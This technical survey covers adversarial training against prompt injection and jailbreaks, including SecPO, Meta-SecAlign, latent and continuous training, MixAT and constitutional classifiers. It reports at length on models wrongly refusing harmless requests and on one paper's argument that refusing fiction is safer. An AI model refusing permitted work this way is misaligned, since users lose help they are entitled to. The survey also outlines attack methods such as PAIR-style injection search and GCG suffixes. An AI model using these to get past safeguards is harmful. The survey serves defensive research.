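Defenders define injected instructions by where the text comes from, because wording alone cannot distinguish an attack from a legitimate request. "Send the invoice to Anna" is legitimate if the user types it but an attack if a stranger has planted it in a web page.

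The software around the model puts each piece of text in a labelled message. The developer's and user's messages are trusted, and anything retrieved from outside goes into a separate untrusted message. As in the earlier product review example, the attacker controls only untrusted text, but they may know the exact message format and use it to imitate a trusted message. The attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker asked, even if it also completes the user's task.

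This definition helps explain why the training can preserve ordinary performance. Image classifiers can lose accuracy when they stop using fragile but informative features. But obeying an instruction on a web page doesn't help a model summarize the page, so the model can learn to ignore the instruction without writing worse summaries. Robustness and ordinary performance conflict again if the user asks the model to carry out the instructions in an email.

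### Fixed injections and the Meta-SecAlign recipe

*SecAlign* (2024) treated the defence as a matter of preference between two answers, one to the user and one to the attacker. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, improved the recipe. (Sizhe Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, is the first author of both this paper and *SecPO*.) They build each training example from a public collection of ordinary instructions:

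1. Take an instruction and its data, such as a request for a recipe and the word "omelette".
2. Insert an unrelated instruction into the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga.
3. Give the original model the request without the insertion, and store its recipe as the preferred answer.
4. Give the original model only the inserted question, and store its reply as the rejected answer.

Nobody has to label anything, and the inserted instructions can be harmless because the model is learning which message to obey. Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For an injected input $x_{\text{inj}}$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

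$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability from the original model, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

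The original SecAlign recipe made agents much worse at ordinary tasks. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. The attack does not adapt to the model.

| Training | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% |
| Model's own answers, injections always at the end | 15.5% | 0% |
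| An older model's answers, varied positions | 15.5% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign: own answers and varied positions | 84.5% | 1.9% |

During training, SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the data. The model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, which in AgentDojo was often the user's own request, so it returned nothing. An agent that does nothing also can't carry out an attack, so its 0% attack success rate is meaningless. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning. It also trains the model on its own answers instead of stored answers from an older model, so that the model doesn't learn to copy another model's style. With either change alone, utility was 15.5%.

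The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% is specific to this model, which often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated the same calls before training. AgentDojo utility fell by 1.0 to 2.1 points for three other models. The 70-billion-parameter model lost at most 2.7 points across eight tests of ordinary ability.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues tested whether training a model to ignore instructions in data makes it worse at handling text that contains them. They asked models to paraphrase commands. The hardened model paraphrased 78.9% correctly, compared with 19.8% for the original, which tended to carry out the commands instead.

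Meta-SecAlign's main weakness is that it never searches for injections that work. Random edits gave malware detectors little protection for the same reason. Chen, Peng and colleagues hardened a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, with Meta-SecAlign's recipe and tested it with three adaptive attacks, which revise their injections or train an attacking model against the target model. The attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time on average.

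### Searching for stronger injections

Secure Preference Optimization (SecPO) changes both the training attacks and the loss. Its attack search adapts PAIR, in which one language model writes attacks and another judges them. For each training example, the search works as follows.

1. Start with eight versions of the inserted instruction, each using a different style of persuasion.
2. Put each version in the untrusted data and run the current model.
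3. Have the judge score from 1 to 10 how far each answer follows the injection, and suggest improvements.
4. Have the attacking model write eight revised versions, using the recent attempts and the judge's comments.
5. Continue for 30 rounds in all, keep the highest-scoring of the 240 versions, and train on it.

These are the inner and outer steps of Mądry and colleagues, with a language model in place of gradients.

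Full adversarial training on Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. This excludes the attacking and judging models, which ran on Google's servers. The search tested about 4.6 million injections across 19,157 examples. Running the searches for a whole batch of examples at once kept the time manageable.

Chen, Peng and colleagues then used the stored injections for adversarial retraining of a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which took seven hours on eight GPUs.

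They also tried training against an attack that takes less compute and directly changes the model's internal representation of the text, possibly in ways that no written text could. None of the six versions worked better than training on fixed injections. In the worst, the score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, fell from 46.5% before any hardening to 25.9%, and attacks from a fixed set still succeeded more often than after training on fixed injections (2.2% against 1.8%). These trials used the DPO loss and at most ten attack steps, so they don't rule out the approach, but they are another case where training against an unrealistic attack reduced ordinary performance without adding protection.

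### A reference model that has not seen the attack

The DPO loss compares the model in training with the original model on the same injected input, which usually stops the model from drifting too far from its starting point. But the original model obeys injections, so staying close to it on these inputs also keeps the model close to the behaviour that training should remove.

The ideal model would answer an injected input as though the injection were absent, and would answer clean inputs exactly as the original model does. Nobody has this ideal model. Its answers to the training inputs are still available, because they are the original model's answers to the clean inputs from which the developer made the injected ones. SecPO therefore gives the original model the clean input $x_{\text{clean}}$:

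$$L_{\text{SecPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x_{\text{clean}})} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right)$$

A model's lead for the preferred answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$ is $g = \ln \pi(y_w) - \ln \pi(y_l)$. The DPO and SecPO losses both equal $-\ln\sigma(\beta(g - g_0))$, where $g$ is the current model's lead on the injected input and $g_0$ is the original model's lead, computed on the injected input in DPO and on the clean input in SecPO.

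Suppose that the original model has a lead of −40 on an injected input, so it favours the attacker's answer, and a lead of 100 on the clean version. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in these experiments, the losses are:

| Stage of training | Lead on the injected input | DPO loss | SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | 0.693 | 14.000 |
| The preferred answer is ahead | 20 | 0.002 | 8.000 |
| As far ahead as on the clean input | 100 | 0.000 | 0.693 |

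When the lead is 20, DPO makes only a small update, even though a stronger injection could easily reverse a lead that small. SecPO's loss is still large at that point, and its update is about 400 times as large as DPO's.

The DPO and SecPO losses update the model in the same direction on any one example and differ only in the size of the update. SecPO makes its largest updates where the injection changed the original model's preference most. A higher learning rate would not have this effect because it would enlarge every update equally. In a comparison on identical data, the average log-probability of the rejected answers fell to about −400 with DPO and −700 with SecPO.

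Chen, Peng and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, minimizing the SecPO loss is equivalent to rewarding secure answers while staying close to the ideal model. The proof assumes that the preferred answers come from a particular random process, and they acknowledge that no one has shown that their fixed pairs satisfy this assumption. The evidence for the new loss is therefore mainly experimental.

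Neither loss trains the model on clean inputs. TRADES, described earlier, has a separate term for accuracy on clean inputs, but SecPO relies on the model applying what it learns from injected inputs to clean ones.

### Attack success after training

The table gives attack success rates on short instruction-following tasks from the SEP benchmark. The second-to-last column shows results for Meta-SecAlign with the searched injections added, and the last column shows results when its DPO loss is also replaced with SecPO's. An attack counts as successful if any of the permitted attempts works.

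| Model | Attack | Attempts | Original | Meta-SecAlign | With search | With search and SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genetic | 800 | 100.0% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TAP | 800 | 100.0% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 10 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic | 800 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | TAP | 800 | 100.0% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
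| Qwen3.6-27B | PISmith | 10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

For Llama, the average success rate of the three attacks fell from 89.6% with Meta-SecAlign to 10.5% with SecPO. That average combines two attacks with 800 attempts and one with ten, so the separate rows are more informative. None of the three was used in training, though Genetic and TAP, like the training attack, use language models to revise their injections. PISmith trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning.

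Both changes clearly helped. The new loss mattered more for Qwen under the Genetic attack, perhaps because Qwen's training injections had been optimized against Llama and were weaker against Qwen. But the comparison adds the two changes in only one order. Chen, Peng and colleagues also trained Qwen with the SecPO loss on fixed injections, which cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attack from 2.2% to 0.7%. They did not run the adaptive AgentDojo attack against that version, so it is unclear how much of the protection would remain without the compute-intensive search.

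The new loss, SecPO, also did not outperform DPO against every attack. One attack that uses the model's internal numbers to imitate trusted formatting succeeded 10.6% of the time after training with SecPO and 9.7% of the time after training with DPO, both on injections found by search.

On AgentDojo, the Genetic attack with 800 attempts succeeded in 63 of 80 cases (78.8%) against Meta-SecAlign and 7 of 80 (8.8%) against SecPO. It succeeded in 65 against the original Qwen model. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for SecPO runs from 3.6% to 17.2%. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded only 2.2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, so that test alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. All the AgentDojo runs also used a separate defence built into the benchmark, which repeats the user's request to the model, so training alone did not produce the 8.8%.

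SecPO's protection extended to agent tasks, although its training examples contained none. On DTaP, a larger collection of simulated agent tasks, fixed but strong injections succeeded in 50.8% of 1,838 cases against the original Qwen model, 45.9% against Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% against SecPO. SecPO failed in 12.3% of the hardest cases, where the injection concerned the same subject as the user's task, such as a request to alter a diagnosis the user had asked for. Although trained only on text, it also withstood every attack in a test where the injected instructions were part of an image and the attacker had 1,600 attempts.

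### Benign utility after training

The averages suggest that SecPO slightly improves ordinary performance, but the separate scores are less favourable.

| Test | Llama, original | Llama, SecPO | Qwen, original | Qwen, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 46.5% | 46.3% | 84.8% | 84.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 23.7% | 24.2% | 81.3% | 80.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.9% | 81.3% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
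| Minerva Math | 49.2% | 50.1% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| AlpacaEval2 (following instructions) | 23.7% | 23.7% | 80.6% | 82.9% |
| SEP (following instructions) | 55.4% | 59.4% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Mean | 46.9% | 47.5% | 88.9% | 89.1% |

Llama's higher average comes from SEP, where another language model compares each answer with a reference. On the other tests, its average fell from 45.2% to 45.1%. Qwen lost between 0.2 and 0.9 points on all four knowledge and mathematics tests and gained on the two tests judged by a language model. The largest loss was Llama's 1.6 points on GSM8K. All these losses are small enough to be due to chance, so "no noticeable loss" is a fair description. The average gains are weak evidence of an improvement.

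Scores on agent tasks hardly changed either. Qwen completed 88 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks after training and 87 before. On AgentDyn, where an agent has to change its plans in response to what it reads, it completed 43 of 60 both times. It completed 47 when trained with the SecPO loss on fixed injections. The stronger injections may therefore have reduced performance a little, but a difference of four tasks is too small to tell.

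### What the training leaves unprotected

SecPO depends on the software labelling every piece of text correctly. If the software puts a stranger's email in a trusted message, the training offers no protection, because the model has learned to follow instructions in trusted messages. Some tasks also need a finer distinction than trusted and untrusted. For example, a user might ask an agent to follow a supplier's payment instructions but nothing else in the supplier's email. Chen, Peng and colleagues leave that problem open.

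The main experiments also switched off reasoning, the intermediate text that many models write before answering. Some evidence suggests that the stored injections help reasoning models too. When Chen, Peng and colleagues used them in SecOPD, a different training method, the success rate of DTaP attacks against Qwen with reasoning switched on fell from 48.4% to 15.5%. The 15.5% rate is about twice that of the SecPO model without reasoning.

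The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also finished that task, so the user might notice nothing wrong. An attacker can also supply false information instead of instructions, such as a made-up fault report that leads a coding agent to install the wrong software. The comparison with a clean input helps little here, because if the same report could have been honest, the model cannot recover the input that the attacker altered.

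On AgentDojo, successful attacks cost an average of $34.90 against SecPO, up from $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign. These averages exclude failed attacks. The higher price would deter someone hoping for a small profit, but not an attacker who wants access to a company's files.

### Commercial agents

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes similar training for an agent that operates a web browser. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. Before settling on an attack, this model could try it in a simulator and read everything the browser agent did in response, including reasoning that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that worked, and all Atlas users had the new version by 22 December 2025.

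The account shows that OpenAI considered the method practical enough for a widely used product. It gives no attack success rate before or after training and no scores on ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show how much protection users gained or what they lost in ordinary performance. OpenAI expected that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved.

At OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) later used a larger version of this approach in *GPT-Red*, training an attacking model and a group of defending models against each other. The attacker earned a reward for a successful injection that the threat model allowed, such as altering a single search result. A defender earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, which discouraged it from simply refusing to act. The attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks when it faced only one defender,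 so training against several forced it to find the particular weaknesses of each.

OpenAI used the resulting injections to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios held out of training, the attacker succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts on average. On a harder test, with unfamiliar kinds of task and stronger attacks than those used in training, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. These tests compare GPT-5.6 with older models that also differed in other ways, so they cannot isolate the effect of training on the injections. In a smaller controlled experiment, however, defenders trained against an improving attacker became more robust than those trained against an unchanging one. Wallace and colleagues also measured how often the model refused harmless requests, but their main results are about robustness.

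Google had reported numbers more than a year earlier in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which describes how it trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful injections, paired with safe answers that the model had produced when warned about the attack. The table compares Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 2.0. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar.

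| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

These are the rates for the best injection each attack found, usually after thousands of queries. The average fell from 89.4% to 42.1%, a drop of about 47 percentage points that Google reports as 47%. The training stopped Beam Search, which adds strings of random-looking text, but hardly affected TAP on the unfamiliar tool. The evidence on ordinary performance is also weak. Google cites Gemini 2.5's high score on a public leaderboard, but that doesn't show how the same model would have done without the training.

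Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic as another developer that uses reinforcement learning to make models resist malicious inputs. The most useful figures on Anthropic's models come from outside the company. Chen, Peng and colleagues measured a 2.2% attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 on DTaP, lower than SecPO's 7.6%. But Claude completed only 58.2% of users' tasks during these attacks, compared with 74.5% for SecPO. On AgentDyn's harmless tasks, it completed 70.0%, compared with 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Chen, Peng and colleagues attribute much of the AgentDyn shortfall to refusals of harmless tasks. Security training could be the cause, but there is no unhardened version of Claude Opus 5 to compare it with.

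### SecPO's claim to be first

Chen, Peng and colleagues write in *SecPO* that nobody in the literature had reported success with adversarial training against prompt injection. Google's results from May 2025 and OpenAI's from July 2026 contradict this claim as worded, though Google's success, a fall of 47 points, was partial. *SecPO* cites OpenAI's work and elsewhere narrows the claim by noting that such large-scale methods remain proprietary. It also describes an earlier published method, ARLAS, which gained only about one point against weak AgentDojo attacks.

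Several other groups worked on the same idea at almost the same time. *CoDeL* and *CoER* (both September 2026) train a defender against attacks that evolve with it, and *AdvSim2Real* (October 2026) trains web agents in a simulated web. SecPO is more distinctive for its openness. Its model weights, code and optimized injections are public, along with a matching model trained with the Meta-SecAlign recipe, so other researchers can attack both models and measure the loss of utility themselves.

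## Training language models against harmful requests

A model can learn to ignore injected instructions because they arrive in text that its software has marked as untrusted. Harmful requests from the user arrive as trusted text, just as harmless ones do, so the model has to judge what each request means. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with serious wrongdoing. A jailbreak disguises such a request so that the model answers it, and adversarial training teaches the model to refuse the disguised versions too.

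Adversarial training makes image classifiers mislabel some ordinary photographs. A language model trained this way may instead refuse harmless requests that resemble the attacks it trained on, even if its scores on ordinary tests stay the same.

### Wrongful refusals

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures how often models refuse harmless requests, an error called wrongful refusal. It contains 250 harmless questions, 25 of each of ten types, that share words or subjects with harmful ones. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some apply a violent word to a harmless target such as weeds, and others concern video games or fictional characters. It also includes 200 harmful questions, made by slightly editing the harmless ones, to detect models that answer everything.

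Two people read each answer and classed it as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without its original system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to models reacting to particular words instead of the meaning of the whole question.

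Later studies often replace the human readers with automated checks. Some search the answers for stock refusal phrases, but a polite answer that redirects the user may contain none. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) therefore used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

OR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, applies the same idea to about 80,000 machine-written harmless prompts. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes OR-Bench's control set as 600 toxic prompts in ten categories that models commonly refuse, and notes that XSTest may be getting easier for the newest models. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends XSTest to 580 prompts of 12 types and adds a companion set of longer conversations.

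These benchmarks consist of deliberately confusing prompts, so a model refuses them more often than it refuses ordinary harmless requests. Suppose a model refuses half of the harmless prompts in XSTest. If 1% of a service's harmless requests resembled those prompts and the model answered all the others, it would wrongly refuse 0.5% of all harmless requests.

### How a knowledge score can hide refusals

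MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, consists of multiple-choice questions. Suppose that a model assigns these probabilities to the first word of its answer before and after hardening:

| First word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Sorry | 0.00 | 0.80 |

A common scoring method compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. The letter A has the highest in both columns, so hardening doesn't change the model's score, but a user who asked the hardened model this question would most likely get a refusal.

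Standard tests also often omit the chat template, the formatting that marks a prompt as a message from a user. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) gave one hardened model 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, and it refused 308. Without the template, the same model had scored 61.7%, slightly better than its unhardened counterpart at 60.3%.

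Few examination questions resemble a harmful request, even with the right format. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that add text to the prompt. With either defence, the model refused fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and programming questions, but refusals on XSTest rose by 8.3 points with one and 16.1 points with the other.

### Attacks on the words of the prompt

Three training methods from 2024 use much the same loss and differ mainly in where the attack acts. Let $x'$ be a harmful request after the attack, $y$ a refusal, $\hat{y}$ the harmful answer, and $(x_u, y_u)$ an ordinary request with a helpful answer. In its simplest form the loss is

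$$L = -\ln p_\theta(y \mid x') \;+\; \ln p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x') \;-\; \ln p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. A model could satisfy both by refusing every request. The third term is meant to prevent this by training the model to keep answering ordinary requests.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2, a training method that uses an attack called GCG. GCG appends a string of text to the request and uses gradients to choose replacements for parts of that string that make the harmful answer more likely. One GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters took about 20 minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU. At that speed, running eight new attacks for each of 500 training updates would take more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

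R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attacks and improving them as the model changes. For each update, it draws eight from the pool, runs five more steps of GCG on them against the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The whole run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. (Training attacks may not need to be as long as real ones. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues that training on appended strings of one length protects against strings whose length is quadratically larger.)

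The GCG attack succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Mazeika and colleagues compared this with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct and concluded that R2D2 preserved general performance. Zephyr 7B is a closer comparison because it was trained from the same base model with a similar recipe. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran MT-Bench on both, Zephyr scored 7.28 and the R2D2 model scored 5.74.

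They also wrote 40 plainly harmless requests in the style of the harmful training requests, which were mostly short commands. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". The ordinary conversations in the third term apparently included too few short commands to stop the model from treating the command form as a sign of harm.

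### Attacks on the representation of the words

A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Continuous adversarial training, the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, makes a small change to each embedding in the request, using ten gradient steps to make the harmful answer more likely, much as PGD does with pixels. The altered embeddings usually correspond to no real text, so the attack is unrealistic in the same way as one that produces an impossible traffic record.

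The second term of the loss has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of the harmful answer from 1% to 0.01% lowers $\ln p$ from −4.6 to −9.2, although the answer was already very unlikely. Models trained this way tended to keep reducing this term and to stop answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues added a cut-off, beyond which further reductions have almost no effect on the loss, and used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

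Their second version, CAPO, uses no ordinary conversations. It compares the model in training with the original model, as DPO does, but gives the original model the request without the attack. SecPO later made a similar change in training against injected instructions. The table shows both versions on Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft. Each attack figure comes from 40 harmful requests.

| Measure | Original | Continuous | CAPO |
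|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.4% | 67.3% | 67.2% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 8.14 | 7.39 | 7.53 |
| Harmless commands answered | 97.5% | 65% | 90% |
| GCG success | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| PAIR success | 40% | 40% | 0% |

The attacks on embeddings contributed to the protection. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO on another small model without these attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation for why embedding changes that match no real text can help. In a simplified transformer, an upper bound on the error under real text attacks gets smaller as the embedding changes used in training get larger.

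### Attacks inside the model

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack deeper, to the activations that the model computes as it processes a request. They expected these to represent ideas more abstractly than the words do, so that one change might stand for many different disguises. If $f_\theta$ is the part of the network before the attack and $g_\theta$ the part after it, the attacker looks for

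$$\delta = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \hat{y}\big)$$

and the model then learns to refuse with $\delta$ in place. They attacked four layers spread through the network, changing only the activations that belong to the request. For Llama 3, the term that preserves ordinary behaviour was a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the hardened model's predictions on ordinary conversations.

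The table compares the original Llama-3-8B with a version trained to refuse undisguised harmful requests and one also trained against attacks on both embeddings and activations.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
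| Relative computation | – | 1 | 9 |

Simple refusal training removed most of the vulnerability to GCG at a ninth of the computation and with no loss on MMLU, but it did not help against PAIR. Training against the internal attacks helped against both but lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that R2D2 took more than 700 times as many passes through the network as their method, but about 36 times as many GPU-hours. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that it took at least 299 times as many passes as continuous training. Xhonneux and colleagues' count assumes 2,000 R2D2 updates with 32 attacks each, while the HarmBench paper describes 500 updates with eight, which would need a sixteenth of the attack computation. The internal attacks take far less computation than GCG by any of these counts, but the largest factors overstate the practical saving.

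### The same tests for all three methods

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) tested all three methods on XSTest and added their own, *MixAT*. It rephrases a harmful request in one of 40 styles of persuasion, then runs the continuous attack on the embeddings of the result. In the last column of the table, a harmful request counts as a failure if any of seven kinds of attack worked on it.

| Model | Training | MMLU | XSTest questions answered | Any attack succeeds |
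|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 56.2% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 56.1% | 33.6% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | Continuous | 54.8% | 50.8% | 70.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 55.8% | 74.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 60.8% | 98.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Continuous | 58.0% | 48.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent | 58.3% | 63.6% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 59.1% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
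| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 81.1% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Continuous | 79.7% | 42.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MixAT | 80.7% | 47.2% | 7.5% |

The hardened models in the table all lost three points or less on MMLU, but they answered far fewer XSTest questions. R2D2 has the widest gap, losing 0.1 points on MMLU and 65.2 on XSTest. MixAT lowered the largest model's MMLU score by 0.4 points and its XSTest answer rate by 51.6 points.

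The latent model answered 63.6% of XSTest, much less than the 99.8% that Sheshadri and colleagues reported for harmless requests. They had GPT-4 write those requests in the style of the harmful ones and detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. XSTest was probably the harder test, and phrase matching may also have missed some refusals. When Dékány and colleagues trained their own latent model with the published code, it answered 84.4% of XSTest but was easier to attack, with a failure rate of 67.5%.

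The MixAT paper concludes that MixAT has the best balance of robustness and utility. The Zephyr results support this over R2D2 and continuous training, since MixAT did better than both on XSTest and against attacks. On Llama 3, however, MixAT refused more harmless questions than the latent model did, although it failed less often under attack. The attack figures come from only 40 harmful requests, so the gap between 40% and 25% is a difference of six requests.

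MixAT trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so a developer can later adjust the balance between protection and utility by scaling the added weights. Scaling them to between half and full strength kept most of the protection with little loss of utility on Zephyr. Going above full strength caused many more wrongful refusals. Generating attacks in advance saves work but was not worthwhile, because the failure rate on Llama 3 rose from 25% to 52.5% when all the attacks targeted the original model instead of the current one.

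### Results from 2026

Training on newer attacks has not removed the problem. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to rewrite harmful requests, then trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist the rewrites that worked. The resulting model refused none of 100 ordinary requests from Alpaca, but this was an easy test because Alpaca also supplied the ordinary examples for training. On XSTest, the model answered only 44.4% of the harmless questions.

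The model answered 96% of the questions about the privacy of public figures but only 8% of those about violence in games, films and similar settings. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this pattern, arguing that many real jailbreaks use fiction, so a model that refuses suspicious fiction is safer. That could be reasonable for some services, but a novelist or a game designer would find the model much less useful. Besides wrongly refusing questions about fiction, the model did worse on MT-Bench, where its score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, mainly on tasks that need reasoning.

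Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, avoid training on a fixed refusal. They give the original model a plain harmful request and record its activations at the last few positions before it starts to answer. The hardened model then reads a disguised version of the request and learns to produce the same activations:

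$$L = \sum_{\ell,\,t} \big\| h_\theta(x')[\ell,t] - h_{\theta_0}(x)[\ell,t] \big\|^2$$

Here $h[\ell,t]$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $\theta_0$ is the original model. A second term applies the same loss to undisguised ordinary requests, which keeps the model's activations on them close to the original ones. Training needs only about 100 harmful pairs and 100 ordinary requests, and does not need the long reasoning that these models write before answering.

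On four of five reasoning models, the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks fell to 4% or less. MMLU scores stayed within a few points of the original, but that test can miss wrongful refusals. In principle, the method should not change how the model judges plain requests, because it copies the original model's response to them. But the ordinary examples contain no disguises, so the model could still learn to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. It might then refuse a harmless request written as a story.

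### Classifiers for one subject

Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and trains separate classifiers to guard it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) does this for a narrow subject area, chiefly information that could help someone make chemical or similar weapons. A written set of rules, the "constitution", states which content in the area is harmful and which is acceptable. Language models use the rules to generate synthetic examples of both. Anthropic then varies the examples to imitate attackers' disguises, adds a large pool of harmless text to limit false alarms, and trains two classifiers:

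- The input classifier reads the user's request and can block it before the model answers.
- The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

An attacker has to get past both the input classifier and the output classifier. If a disguised request gets past the input classifier, the output classifier may still recognize the answer as harmful. The input classifier can also catch requests designed to make the answer unrecognizable to the output classifier.

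The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the system by 23.7%.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because some answers look harmless on their own. It also uses a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. If the small classifier adds 1% to the model's computation, the large one adds 25%, and 4% of exchanges reach the large one, the average overhead is 1% + 0.04 × 25%, or 2%. Part of the screening uses probes, which are small classifiers that read activations the language model has already computed. Together these changes cut the computation to a fortieth of what a single large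 classifier of whole exchanges would need, with a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

These refusal rates can't be compared directly with the hardened models' much worse XSTest results, because real traffic contains few confusing requests and the classifiers guard only one subject. If 0.74% of harmless requests in real traffic resembled XSTest and the others were unaffected, MixAT's loss of 51.6 points on XSTest would also add about 0.38 points of refusals. These results therefore don't show which system would refuse more requests from the same users.

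The narrow approach still has a clear advantage in ordinary performance. A person who asks for a detective story or help with a computer program gets the original model's answer unless a classifier raises a false alarm. Anthropic can also change the rules and retrain the classifiers without retraining the language model. But the classifiers give no protection against harmful requests on other subjects, and they use computation on every request. Dékány and colleagues estimate that hardening their 32-billion-parameter model cost about $53, with no added cost per use.

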